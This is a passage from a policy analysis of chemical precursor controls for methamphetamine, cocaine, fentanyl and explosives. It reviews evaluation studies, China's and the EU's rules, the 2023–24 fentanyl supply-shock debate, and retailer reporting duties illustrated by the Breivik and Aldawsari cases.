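The method's weak point is its estimate of the price without imports, which nobody can observe. The estimate comes from a model, and a different model could give a different answer. The price rises are also hard to reconcile with Dobkin and colleagues, who found none, although data on illegal drug prices are poor enough that two careful studies can disagree. Both studies support the view that most of the intended effect disappeared. The 83% loss refers only to the effect on price. It does not mean that 83% of drug use continued, because that depends on how strongly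 users respond to the remaining price rise.

The move of manufacture to Mexico lasted. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes a shift from the United States to Mexico over the past two decades. Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine from 2005 and banned nearly all uses of it in 2008, and Mexican authorities now seize mostly other precursors. Methamphetamine in the United States is now cheaper and more potent than it was in the early 1990s, according to Midgette and Reuter (2024).

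According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, the quantity of methamphetamine precursors seized worldwide fell by 85% between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of the drug tripled. UNODC attributes the gap to larger-scale production, its move to countries with weaker controls, and changes in how governments report.

### Which controls worked

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 quantitative studies of 37 measures against drug chemicals. They judged 14 of the measures effective and 23 ineffective. Twenty of the studies come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. None covers fentanyl, the drug that now worries American governments most, so the review does not show whether controls work on it.

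The ineffective measures each had one or more of three faults. One was covering chemicals that illegal producers were not using. In 2005 the United States extended its controls on acetic anhydride, which heroin producers need, to mixtures that contain it. But producers used the pure chemical, which the 1988 law already covered, and the price and purity of heroin did not change. The rule may still have prevented producers from switching to mixtures later.

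Other measures focused on small producers, although large producers supplied most of the market. Giommoni and colleagues put the American laws of 2000 and 2005 in this group because large producers did not depend on pharmacies.

Producers could also get around controls by finding another source. When the Czech Republic restricted medicines containing methamphetamine precursors in 2009, organised groups imported them from neighbouring countries that had not tightened their rules. After Canada began requiring dealers in ephedrine and pseudoephedrine to hold licences in 2003, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose, possibly because large Mexican producers replaced smaller ones.

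Effectiveness also varied by where in the supply chain a measure applied. By the review's count, 5 of 10 wholesale measures were effective, compared with 7 of 25 retail measures. Both company closures were effective. Some of the retail successes were modest. Mississippi's limits on shop sales count as a success because police found 63% fewer laboratories, which does not establish that anyone used less of the drug.

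The other closure, in Mexico, also removed a supplier that a large part of the market depended on. In 2007 Mexican authorities took action against Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The number of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 35% and had only partly recovered by 2013.

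The figure of 14 out of 37 doesn't give the odds that a new control will work, because the measures overlap and some came so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects. The review counts the closure of the two suppliers in May 1995 and the 1993 law, whose final regulations appeared that August, as separate successes. Both entries include a fall of about half in Californian hospital admissions, and this is at least partly the same fall.

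### The permanganate rule and cocaine

The longest-lasting success in the review came from regulating potassium permanganate, which producers in South America use to process cocaine. Governments control it in the same way as precursors, although it is not strictly one because it does not become part of the drug. The United States began to regulate it in 1989 under the 1988 law. The price of cocaine rose by 36%, and the disruption lasted one to two years.

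In the early 2000s, American production and exports of sodium permanganate, a direct substitute, rose sharply. In December 2006 the government began regulating it as well, requiring distributors to register with the DEA and keep records of domestic transactions of 55 kg or more and international ones of 500 kg or more. The DEA could revoke the registration of a distributor that endangered public health and safety.

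The price of cocaine in the United States then doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. These measures had recovered little or not at all when the studies ended, five to eight years after the rule.

If the rule caused these changes, they likely lasted because it covered the substitute that producers had already found, and few other chemicals would work as well. Giommoni and colleagues add that cocaine producers cannot move their operations as easily as methamphetamine producers. Methamphetamine producers also have a wider choice of chemicals, and the effects of controls on those chemicals have typically lasted from four months to two years.

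But the evidence that the rule caused the changes is weaker than their size suggests. Giommoni points out that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the market changed almost as soon as the rule took effect. The researchers who credit the rule argue that producers held no stockpiles of the chemical, but cocaine already on its way north should still have delayed the effect.

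A change in Colombian policy is a rival explanation. After Juan Manuel Santos became defence minister in July 2006, his ministry shifted its effort from destroying coca crops to attacking laboratories and shipments, and cocaine seizures rose by 60% between 2006 and 2009. Midgette and Reuter suggest that cheaper methamphetamine may also explain the long decline in American cocaine use. However, a fall in demand alone would normally have lowered the price of cocaine, and the price doubled. Something probably did reduce supply after 2006, but either the Colombian campaign or the permanganate rule could have done so.

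### Doubts about before-and-after evidence

The permanganate result comes from a series of twelve studies led by James Cunningham, which supply much of the evidence on drug precursors. All twelve use a form of interrupted time series analysis. The researchers model the trend and seasonal pattern in monthly or quarterly figures, such as hospital admissions, then test whether the level changed when a new rule took effect. This method can establish that a change took place, but other events at about the same time may have caused some or all of it.

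Reuter and Caulkins (2003) raised this problem early, in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* Cunningham and a colleague had found that methamphetamine admissions in California fell by 35% after the 1988 law took effect in late 1989. Over much the same period, emergency visits involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell sharply, although the law did not apply to marijuana. After traffickers murdered Colombia's leading presidential candidate in August 1989, the Colombian and American governments cracked down on cocaine. Nobody has fully explained why visits for the other drugs fell, but the same cause may account for part of the fall in methamphetamine admissions.

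Reuter and Caulkins also checked the results against other indicators and found mixed support. After the 1995 controls, the share of male arrestees in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. After the 1997 rules implementing the 1996 law, positive tests fell in only one of the five cities with the most methamphetamine use. In the official price series available to them, prices did not rise in 1995, but Dobkin and Nicosia later found that the price tripled that year. Franco cites a later official series with large price spikes after the controls of 1989, 1995 and 1997. The data on illegal drug prices were evidently too rough to rely on alone.

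More recently, Giommoni found inconsistencies within Cunningham's series of studies. Two of them date Mexico's restrictions from November 2005, when the country began to cut imports. A third uses January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to act, and that date coincides with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni has no evidence of deliberate manipulation, but he recommends that researchers register their plans before they see the results. He finds the results on American methamphetamine controls in the 1990s convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia's work supports them.

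Later researchers have mainly responded by using better comparison groups. Dobkin and colleagues compared states that acted at different times, and Freylejer and Orr added distance from the border to the comparison. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), a separate team led by Scott Cunningham, studied Mississippi's 2010 law requiring a prescription for pseudoephedrine. They estimated what would have happened without the law by using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path as Mississippi before the law. The number of laboratories police seized fell by 77%, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

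These designs work best for state laws, because researchers need to compare places the law has reached with places it has not, and a national rule on wholesalers leaves none of the latter within the country. The best-controlled evidence therefore comes from restrictions on shops, which did little to reduce drug use, while the largest reported effects come from before-and-after comparisons. The 1995 result is the best supported of these, because the authorities removed a known and very large share of the supply and other drugs did not follow the same pattern.

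### The cost to people with colds

Millions of people take pseudoephedrine for a blocked nose. Under the 2005 law, buyers must ask for it at the counter, show identification and sign a logbook that warns of up to five years in prison for a false statement. Retailers must train their staff and keep the records for two years. Manufacturers have paid for the main electronic tracking system, and some have tried to make tablets that are harder to turn into methamphetamine.

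Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription for the medicines. GAO found that demand appeared to fall in these states, but it lacked the data to work out the overall cost to consumers, including what they spent to get a prescription. Doctors and pharmacists did not report a large increase in workload.

Reuter and Caulkins point out that such costs may continue long after the benefits have faded, because illegal producers can adapt to a rule while lawful buyers and sellers must keep following it. A control that looks worthwhile in its first year could therefore have costs that exceed its benefits over ten years. More than twenty years later, researchers still cannot say how often this happens. Giommoni listed the side effects on the legal economy among the questions for future studies to answer.

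## Fentanyl precursors: China's controls and the chemicals that replaced listed ones

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors have used as a painkiller and anaesthetic since the 1960s. Illegally made fentanyl is the main cause of overdose deaths in the United States. Fentanyl is so potent that three to five tonnes of it in pure form would meet a year's American demand for illegal opioids, according to a 2022 estimate by a commission created by Congress. The precursors for that much would fit in one shipping container.

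Most fentanyl precursors come from China, and criminal groups in Mexico turn them into the drug, so the United States depends on other governments to control the companies that sell the precursors. The DEA cannot close these companies itself the way it closed two American suppliers of methamphetamine precursors in 1995.

### The 1988 convention and its warning system

Nearly every government has joined the UN's 1988 convention against drug trafficking. Article 12 requires members to prevent the diversion of chemicals that drug producers often use, which the convention lists in two tables. Table I mainly covers precursors in the strict sense, meaning chemicals that become part of the drug. Table II mainly covers solvents and acids, such as acetone and sulphuric acid, which lawful industry uses in very large quantities.

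Governments must monitor trade in both Table I and Table II chemicals. For Table I chemicals only, a country also has the right to request notice of every shipment before it leaves the exporting country. The notice lists the seller, buyer, chemical, quantity, and expected time and place of arrival.

Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through a pre-export notification system called PEN Online. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 experts that monitors the UN drug treaties, runs it. An exporter applies to its own government, which enters the planned shipment in the system. Officials in the importing country then check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible need for that amount. If they object, the exporting government can stop the shipment. Mishra reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that more than 190 countries and territories took part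 in 2025 and monitored over 34,000 planned shipments.

In March 2025 authorities used PEN Online to stop three tonnes of 1-boc-4-piperidone, a fentanyl precursor that governments had voted to add to Table I a year earlier. The INCB estimates that the shipment could have yielded 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl, or 700 million to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. Even 1.4 tonnes is more than a quarter of a year's American supply, by the 2022 estimate. The control worked because the chemical was listed, the shipment was in PEN Online, and officials acted on the notice before the goods reached illegal producers.

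The number of doses measures how much fentanyl the chemical could have made. It would equal the amount of fentanyl prevented only if the producers could not buy from another seller or use a different chemical.

PEN Online does little about substitutes that are not in the convention's tables. Before the INCB recommends adding a chemical, it must normally find that drug producers use it frequently and that the resulting drugs cause serious harm, so a new substitute has to be in common use before it qualifies. Governments then vote on the recommendation in the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs. Because of this delay, the INCB has kept a special surveillance list of chemicals outside the tables since 1998. Governments ask companies to watch for suspicious orders of these chemicals, but the convention does not oblige anyone to control them.

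### China's controls on the drug and then on its ingredients

*Illicit Fentanyl And China's Role* (Barrios and Senger, 2026) reports that 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. China already controlled fentanyl and some named variants, but a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell a drug that was not on the list. On 1 May 2019 China began to control fentanyl-type drugs as a class defined by chemical structure, and direct shipments to the United States then almost stopped.

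American deaths involving synthetic opioids, most of them from fentanyl, still doubled from about 36,000 in 2019 to 72,776 in 2023. Mexican groups bought precursors from China and made the drug themselves. This was displacement on a large scale, though some of it might have happened anyway, because Mexican groups had begun making fentanyl before 2019.

Governments then tried to control the precursors. Seven are now in Table I. As governments listed the first of these, producers switched to others that were listed only later.

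| Fentanyl precursors | UN vote to add them to Table I | Control in China |
|---|---|---|
| First two | March 2017 | February 2018 |
| Next three | March 2022 | September 2024 |
| Next two | March 2024 | July 2025 |

The longest delay was partly political. China suspended cooperation on drug control with the United States in August 2022, during a dispute over Taiwan, and resumed it after President Biden met President Xi in November 2023. Producers had two and a half years when three precursors were listed internationally but not in China.

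In November 2025, China began requiring permits to export any of 13 listed chemicals to the United States, Canada or Mexico. It added three chemicals in May 2026 and two more on 22 September, for a total of 18, and the September change also covers their salts. The rule does not require permits for other destinations, according to China Daily's *Misuse of two chemicals in drugs flagged* (2026). Unless another Chinese rule applies, a trader in another country could buy a listed chemical and send it on to Mexico. American thiodiglycol reached Iraq by a similar route in the 1980s.

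Chinese authorities also warn companies about unlisted chemicals. Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026) reports warnings about eight such chemicals in May 2026 and two in September. One of the September chemicals is tartaric acid, which food companies and winemakers use widely, so a strict permit system would be hard to justify. A warning still has some legal force, because a seller who knowingly supplies a drug producer can be prosecuted as an accomplice.

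Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly China enforces these controls. Its embassy in Washington says the government closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025 and removed about 160,000 advertisements. But an employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei province said the company could still sell controlled chemicals, including to Mexico, and that it was "not much trouble", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests*. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, Liu (2026) argues that Congress should judge China by refused export licences, customs seizures, prosecutions and blocked payments. Longer lists of controlled chemicals are weak evidence of enforcement on their own, because a government can announce a new control without enforcing it.

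### New suppliers, new routes and old advertisements

India has a large chemical industry and is the most obvious alternative source. In their 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies named it alongside China as a source of drug precursors. In January 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged two Indian companies with supplying fentanyl precursors. These facts suggest a shift towards Indian suppliers but don't show how large it is, and the charges are only allegations.

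Trade records also suggest that supply has shifted. NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), from a research institute at the University of Virginia, examined shipments of suspect chemicals to Mexico between January 2020 and April 2026. Total volume stayed roughly stable, while the routes, intermediary countries, sending companies and types of chemical all changed. This pattern is consistent with displacement and substitution, but the records contain more chemicals linked to cocaine and methamphetamine than to fentanyl, so a small rise or fall in fentanyl precursors could go unnoticed in the total. In addition, some of the apparent transit countries are only where a company is registered, and the goods never pass through them.

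Sellers can also stay visible online after the authorities act against them. The DEA has seized the web domains of some Chinese chemical companies, but a company can keep advertising on wholesale marketplaces. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026), an investigation for the non-profit C4ADS, found advertisements from nine such sellers on three marketplaces registered in the United States. American authorities had sanctioned five of the sellers, indicted two and seized the domains of the other two. Products advertised on these sites included fentanyl precursors and nitazenes, another family of powerful synthetic opioids.

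American law forbids dealings with the five sanctioned companies, so hosting their advertisements may be illegal. No comparable ban covers the other four. An advertisement does not prove that a company still ships the chemical, since some listings may be old. But the marketplaces are easier to act against than the sellers, because they are registered in the United States.

### The evidence for a supply shock

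Deaths involving synthetic opioids fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024. The provisional count for 2025 is 37,393, about half the 2023 figure. If China's controls caused much of this decline, they would be among the most successful upstream controls on record.

Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and three colleagues made a cautious case for this in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in *Science* in January 2026. A supply shock is a sudden event that makes a product much scarcer or more plentiful. Australia had one in the early 2000s, when a heroin shortage cut opioid overdose deaths by 60%.

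The first piece of evidence is a fall in purity, since drug dealers who run short often dilute what they have instead of raising the price. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the average purity of fentanyl powder tested by the DEA peaked at roughly 25% in 2023 and fell to about 11% by the end of 2024. Fentanyl seizures also fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Weaker enforcement could explain the drop in seizures, but the researchers think this unlikely because fentanyl was such a political priority.

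Users complained of a shortage at about the same time. The researchers searched drug forums on Reddit for words such as "drought" and read the posts to check that they concerned fentanyl. Complaints jumped in July 2023 and became so common that moderators temporarily banned them. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, by Vangelov and Reuter, reports a separate analysis of one fentanyl forum. "Drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads between January 2020 and June 2023 (about one in 760), and in 143 of 3,993 threads from July 2023 to October 2024 (about one in 28).

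This evidence doesn't show where the shortage began, so the researchers looked at Canada, where much of the fentanyl is made locally instead of in Mexico. Canadian deaths began to fall in the third quarter of 2023, and ambulance calls and hospital admissions for opioids fell too. A conflict between Mexican cartels or a crackdown at the American border should have had little effect on Canadian producers. But Mexican and Canadian producers both buy precursors from China, so a disruption there could explain the declines in both the United States and Canada. The United States and Canada also have quite different drug policies, which makes a purely domestic explanation less likely.

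The researchers do not claim to have proved that the Chinese government caused the fall. They call the shock "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", and Caulkins told the Washington Examiner, in *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, that something may have happened in China "whether it was official action or otherwise". They had no comparison group, and some other event could have affected both countries. They also do not claim that the effect will last or that controls on supply can replace treatment. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* goes further and states that changes in domestic treatment or prevention probably did not drive the reversal.

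### Objections and replies

Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, several months before Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate, which makes it harder to credit Chinese action for the decline. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, points out that relations between the two governments were still tense that summer, and that China would have wanted publicity for a crackdown. Humphreys replies that China may have begun to act before it announced the agreement, which is possible, though he offers it only as a theory.

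New listings cannot have started the decline, because China did not list the next group of fentanyl precursors until September 2024. Quiet enforcement could have started it, or suppliers could have become nervous. The DEA reported in 2025 that some Chinese suppliers were wary of selling these chemicals abroad. If fear of enforcement caused the shortage, the lists may have mattered less than suppliers' belief that they would be enforced.

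Liu accepts that a supply shock is plausible but thinks the evidence is too weak to rank the causes. Other possible causes include wider access to the overdose-reversal medicine naloxone, better access to treatment, changes in how people use drugs, and conflicts within the cartels. The parallel with Canada counts against explanations specific to American policy, but it is weaker evidence against changes that happened in both countries, such as the spread of naloxone or greater caution among users.

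*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared deaths with fentanyl's share of drug seizures in each state. That share fell from 28.8% to 23.2%, which was associated with only 9.2% of the fall in deaths. But the share depends on how many seizures contain fentanyl, not on how much each one contains. If dealers responded to the shortage by diluting the drug, the study would miss most of the effect.

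The most direct challenge came in September 2026. In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues checked whether deaths in each part of the United States had followed the DEA's purity figures, first over a period when purity doubled and then over one when it fell by more than half.

| Region | Change in monthly fentanyl death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity doubled) | Change, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity fell 55%) |
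|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

If purity drove deaths, they should have risen during the first period. They fell everywhere except the West, so something else was already reducing them. In the second period, deaths fell by nearly the same proportion in all four regions. A national shortage could explain this, but so could any other nationwide change.

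Dasgupta and colleagues also compared deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which directly affects overdoses. The correlations were 0.63 and −0.73, both stronger than the 0.37 that the *Science* paper reported for purity. Many things rose or fell together around the pandemic, so such correlations are weak evidence of cause. The purity figures may also exaggerate both the peak and the fall that followed, because in 2023 the DEA shifted its testing towards large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer.

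Their test was limited by its short periods, 15 and 12 months, and by having one national purity series to compare with four regions. They also did not test the Reddit posts or the fall in the number of seizures. In Canada, they found that Toronto's opioid deaths peaked around the start of 2021, while purity there stayed high until early 2024, which weakens the parallel between the two countries for at least one large city.

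There probably was a shortage in 2023 and 2024, since users' complaints and the number of seizures point to one even without the purity figures. It likely prevented some deaths, but the regional figures make it hard to attribute the whole decline to the shortage, and the link to China's controls is weaker still. The decline has also lasted longer than the effects of the 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers, which had mostly gone within 18 months. American deaths were still falling at the end of 2025. Either fentanyl producers have found it harder to adapt than methamphetamine producers did, or other causes have kept deaths falling.

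### Designer precursors in Europe

Some of the chemicals that fentanyl producers switched to have lawful uses. European producers of amphetamine and ecstasy more often use designer precursors, which are chemicals made to replace scheduled ones and have little or no lawful use. These first appeared around 2010. By 2023 they made up about 90% of the key precursors that authorities in the EU seized, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025).

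The Commission traces one series of replacements for a precursor of amphetamine. The EU scheduled the first substitute in late 2013, and seizures of it dropped. A second had emerged by 2018, and producers quickly moved to a third because they expected the EU to schedule the second. The EU scheduled both in 2020, another in 2022 and another in 2023. Seizures of individual chemicals usually dropped after listing, but total seizures of designer precursors rose from 18 tonnes in 2012 to 131 tonnes in 2023. The total varies widely from year to year and depends partly on police effort, but it provides no evidence that listing chemicals one at a time has reduced the supply.

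Scheduling chemicals quickly does seem to help. Authorities had been finding two ecstasy precursors since 2013, but the EU did not schedule them until late 2020, when annual seizures were about 8 tonnes. By contrast, it scheduled two newer chemicals within about two years of their first seizure. By 2023, authorities were finding none of one and about a tenth as much of the other as in 2021.

Checks by lawful suppliers do little to stop designer precursors, which rarely enter lawful trade. The original controls made ordinary suppliers harder to exploit, so criminal groups built a supply chain that avoids those suppliers. Smugglers label the chemicals as other products and use false company names. Customs officers have to identify an unfamiliar chemical, often without a standard name or a reference sample to compare it with.

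### Listing whole families

On 3 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the EU's two existing laws on drug precursors. According to Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, it aims to create a system that can adapt more easily to changes in the drug market, with less paperwork for lawful companies. The proposal was still in the legislative process in June 2026.

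The impact assessment behind the proposal considers covering more chemicals at once, either by naming a family, such as all the esters of a particular chemical, or by giving a formula and stating which parts may vary. The Commission weighed a moderate version covering roughly 100 to 200 substances and a wider one covering 300 to 400. Both would ban designer precursors in general but allow lawful uses, such as research. Under the moderate version, people who need small amounts would only have to notify the authorities, while the wider one would require a special licence for any amount. Scheduling a substance can now take a year, and an urgency procedure would shorten that by about three months.

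The United States, Canada and China already list some drug precursors by family. In March 2024 the UN commission also added a group of related chemicals to Table I, although nobody had ever found most of them in illegal use. Every member of the commission voted for the addition, which departed from the convention's usual requirement for evidence of harm.

Meanwhile, the EU continues to add chemicals under the old rules. It brought nine under control on 18 September 2026, after the first such assessments by its drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). Eight are precursors of synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and the ninth is a precursor of amphetamine; none concerns fentanyl. The agency made its assessments in 2025, so producers still had time to prepare substitutes before the controls took effect.

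Class-wide scheduling of fentanyl-type drugs offers some evidence that the broader approach works. The Commission cites American testimony that far fewer new variants reached the market after the United States controlled the class in 2018 and China followed in 2019. But suppliers have since also offered nitazenes, which were outside that class and which China now controls as a class of their own. Listing a family removes the easiest substitutes at once but leaves chemicals outside the family available. Producers might also turn to more distant chemicals that create more toxic waste.

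The Commission suggests that the moderate version could cut precursor availability by around 60% for at least two years. It also says that no robust prediction is possible, so the figure is best read as a guess based on earlier cases.

### The burden on lawful chemistry

Companies in the EU declared only about 70 kg a year of lawful trade in designer precursors between 2018 and 2022, and 105 companies held a licence for them. A ban would therefore disrupt few sales. Checking whether anything in their catalogues belongs to a banned chemical family would be a greater burden for companies.

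Companies told the Commission that checking a new listing takes one to two hours if it has a standard identification number, and 7 to 12 hours if the law gives only a chemical family or formula. A chemist may have to check by hand, since the same substance can appear under several names. The Commission estimates the total cost of the moderate version at €7.7 million, assuming that about 1,200 companies each spend an hour and a half per substance at €35.65 an hour. These figures imply about 120 substances.

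The estimate uses the shorter time because related chemicals should be quicker to check as a group. If every substance took the 7 to 12 hours that companies reported, the estimate would be about €36 million to €62 million. The true cost is probably somewhere in between, and even the highest figure is modest for an industry of this size. Good search software would reduce the cost, but small companies are less likely to have it.

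The harm to research is harder to quantify. Six of the 15 companies that reported side effects from the trade in designer precursors said the trade had made research more difficult or expensive. One distributor supplies drug researchers with samples that seldom exceed 10 milligrams, far too little for an illegal laboratory to use. An exemption for small amounts would protect this work, but it would not help companies that avoid a whole family of chemicals because they are unsure what the law covers.

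The authorities that would enforce a ban also have doubts. Of the 27 that answered the Commission's survey, only 6 wanted to extend advance listing as far as possible, and 13 wanted a limited extension or none. At a later workshop, national officials said they could not enforce the rules unless the law clearly identified each substance.

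## Explosives precursors: checking buyers and reporting suspicious sales

Someone planning a bombing may need to buy precursors only once, whereas illegal drug producers need them regularly. Many of the ingredients for explosives are also in household goods. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) lists disinfectants, pesticides, shampoos and nail polish removers that contain explosives precursors at low concentrations, while industry uses higher concentrations to treat metal and make medicines. Export licences and shipment notices do little about purchases from local shops, so the EU relies on shops and distributors to notice buyers whose explanations don't make sense.

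Their duties come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021 and replaced a looser law from 2013.

### Restricted and reportable chemicals

Some chemicals are restricted above a set strength, which means nobody may supply them to members of the public, and members of the public may not possess or use them. Other chemicals, and weaker versions of the restricted ones, are only reportable, which means anyone may buy them but the seller must report suspicious purchases. A member of the public is anyone buying for purposes outside their trade, business or profession, including a professional chemist buying for weekend experiments at home.

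A country may relax the ban by licensing members of the public to buy certain restricted chemicals, up to a second, higher limit. The licensing authority considers whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product or an alternative would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years. Each seller records on the licence how much they sold, so the next seller can see what the holder has already bought.

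The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists 17 countries with an outright ban, including France, Italy and Poland, as well as Norway, which is outside the EU but applies this law. Eight others have licensing schemes, though Portugal's covers only one chemical.

### One sale from the seller's side

When a small metal-finishing workshop first orders a restricted chemical from a distributor, the distributor must ask for the workshop representative's identification; the firm's name, address, and tax or registration number; its line of business; and what it will use the chemical for.

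The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) add that the seller should confirm that the buyer's employer has authorised them to buy. Their example is a university student who knows the university's address and tax number and talks knowledgeably about the product, but probably has no authority to order it.

After mostly comparing documents, the distributor must judge whether the intended use fits the buyer's trade. This order is easy to judge because metal finishing is an ordinary use, whereas an order from a bakery would be hard to explain. Many orders fall in between, such as one from a sole trader who restores old cars. The person who decides may be a sales clerk with no training in chemistry.

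The regulation lists warning signs for sellers: a buyer is vague about the use or cannot explain it plausibly, wants unusual quantities or combinations, refuses to show identification, or insists on an unusual method of payment, such as a large amount of cash.

The distributor must refuse to sell to anyone who cannot show a professional need, unless that person holds a licence. If the buyer's documents are in order and only their intention is in doubt, the distributor can choose whether to refuse the sale. The distributor must report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours, even if the sale falls through, to a national contact point that must be available day and night. The 24 hours start when the distributor comes to consider the transaction suspicious, so the deadline does not apply to a distributor who never becomes suspicious.

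If the workshop orders again within a year, the distributor can skip the checks unless the new order differs significantly from earlier ones. The distributor must also judge what counts as a significant difference, though the guidelines give examples, such as a new delivery address or a much larger quantity with no logical explanation. The distributor must keep the details for 18 months in case inspectors or the police ask for them. Sellers and professional users must also report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours of discovering them.

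Each distributor keeps its own records, so none can see a business customer's total purchases, although a licence shows a private buyer's total. American logbooks for cold medicine had a similar weakness before states began to link them electronically.

### Online marketplaces

In September 2017 Ahmed Hassan injured dozens of people with a home-made bomb on a London Underground train at Parsons Green. He had bought one of the ingredients through Amazon with a voucher his college had given him as a prize.

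The 2019 regulation also requires online marketplaces to take steps to inform their sellers of the rules and to help ensure that sellers verify buyers. Marketplaces must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions and must report them within the same 24-hour limit. Sellers remain responsible for checking the buyer's identity and intended use. Sellers outside the EU have the same duties when they supply customers inside it, but national inspectors have little power over traders on other continents.

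### A bomber with a real farm

On 22 July 2011 Anders Behring Breivik set off a van bomb in Oslo's government quarter that killed eight people, then killed 69 more at a Labour Party youth camp. Fertiliser was a main ingredient of the bomb. Breivik had registered a farming company in 2009 and rented a farm in the spring of 2011. That May, a farmers' cooperative delivered several tonnes of fertiliser to him, which was an ordinary order for a farm.

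The checks in the 2019 regulation would probably not have stopped Breivik, even if they had existed when he bought his fertiliser. He could have given the seller identification, a company number and the address of a real farm, and fertiliser is just what a farmer would order. The regulation counts farmers as professional users whether they work full-time or part-time, and whatever the size of their land. A stricter definition would mainly hurt honest smallholders. A seller who questioned him closely about his crops might have become suspicious, but Breivik had worked on his cover for a long time.

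State licensing might not have worked better. Breivik obtained his guns lawfully, as a licensed hunter and a member of a pistol club. Checks on identity and occupation would have found his answers largely true. An AI company checking its customers would have the same difficulty with a malicious employee of a genuine laboratory. Making fertiliser harder to turn into a bomb would address this kind of case more directly, because this safeguard does not depend on what the seller believes.

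The authorities had one lead on Breivik. In late 2010, as part of an international effort to monitor precursors, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had paid a Polish chemical supplier. Breivik was on the list because of a very small purchase. The service had done little with the information by the time of the attacks. The government's inquiry concluded in 2012 that better working methods could have brought him to the service's attention before the attacks, but it found no basis for saying that the service could and should have prevented them.

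### When sellers raise the alarm

Sellers have caught buyers with weaker cover stories. In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas who said he wanted the chemical for research off campus. The freight company handling the delivery also alerted the police. These reports led to an investigation, which found that he had already bought other bomb ingredients and was researching targets. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2012.

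In 2015, staff at a German DIY store reported a couple who had bought an unusually large amount of a precursor under a false name. Police found a pipe bomb at their home near Frankfurt. A court convicted the husband over the bomb but did not find it proven that he had planned an attack.

These two cases are the best argument for the reporting duty. A shop assistant cannot investigate a customer, but the police can search a home, examine a computer and find out what else the person has bought. Requiring identification also makes buying harder and leaves a record of the buyer, even if the seller suspects nothing.

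Police also receive many false alarms along with the genuine tips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sellers in the EU handle a million sales of restricted chemicals a year and ten of the buyers intend to make a bomb. If sellers reported eight of those ten and only one in a thousand honest buyers, the police would receive about 1,008 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred would concern a real plot. Bombers are so rare among buyers that even careful sellers will mostly report innocent people. If the police lack the staff to follow up these reports, they may leave a genuine tip unread.

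### The European record

The EU's first law on explosives precursors took effect in September 2014. Terrorists then used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the Commission concluded that precursors were still too easy to get. It later found that sellers knew too little about the rules and that differences between national regimes left security gaps. In the preamble to the 2019 regulation, the EU says the earlier law helped reduce the threat but did not adequately keep the chemicals from criminals.

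The Commission's 2018 assessment attributes the vast majority of terrorist attacks in the EU, and of their victims, to home-made explosives. This probably overstates what controls on precursors could achieve. Its examples include the Madrid train bombings of 2004, but a Spanish court found that the bombers had used dynamite from a mine. In the Paris attacks of 2015, gunmen killed most of the 130 victims.

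Nobody knows how much the stricter rules have helped since 2021. The Commission adopted a programme in 2020 for monitoring the regulation's results, but no published study appears to isolate its effect on bombings. Attacks are too rare for the kind of statistical comparison researchers made between American states' methamphetamine laws. Counting suspicious-transaction reports would not settle the question either, because reports could rise if there were more plots, or if sales staff were better trained or simply more nervous.

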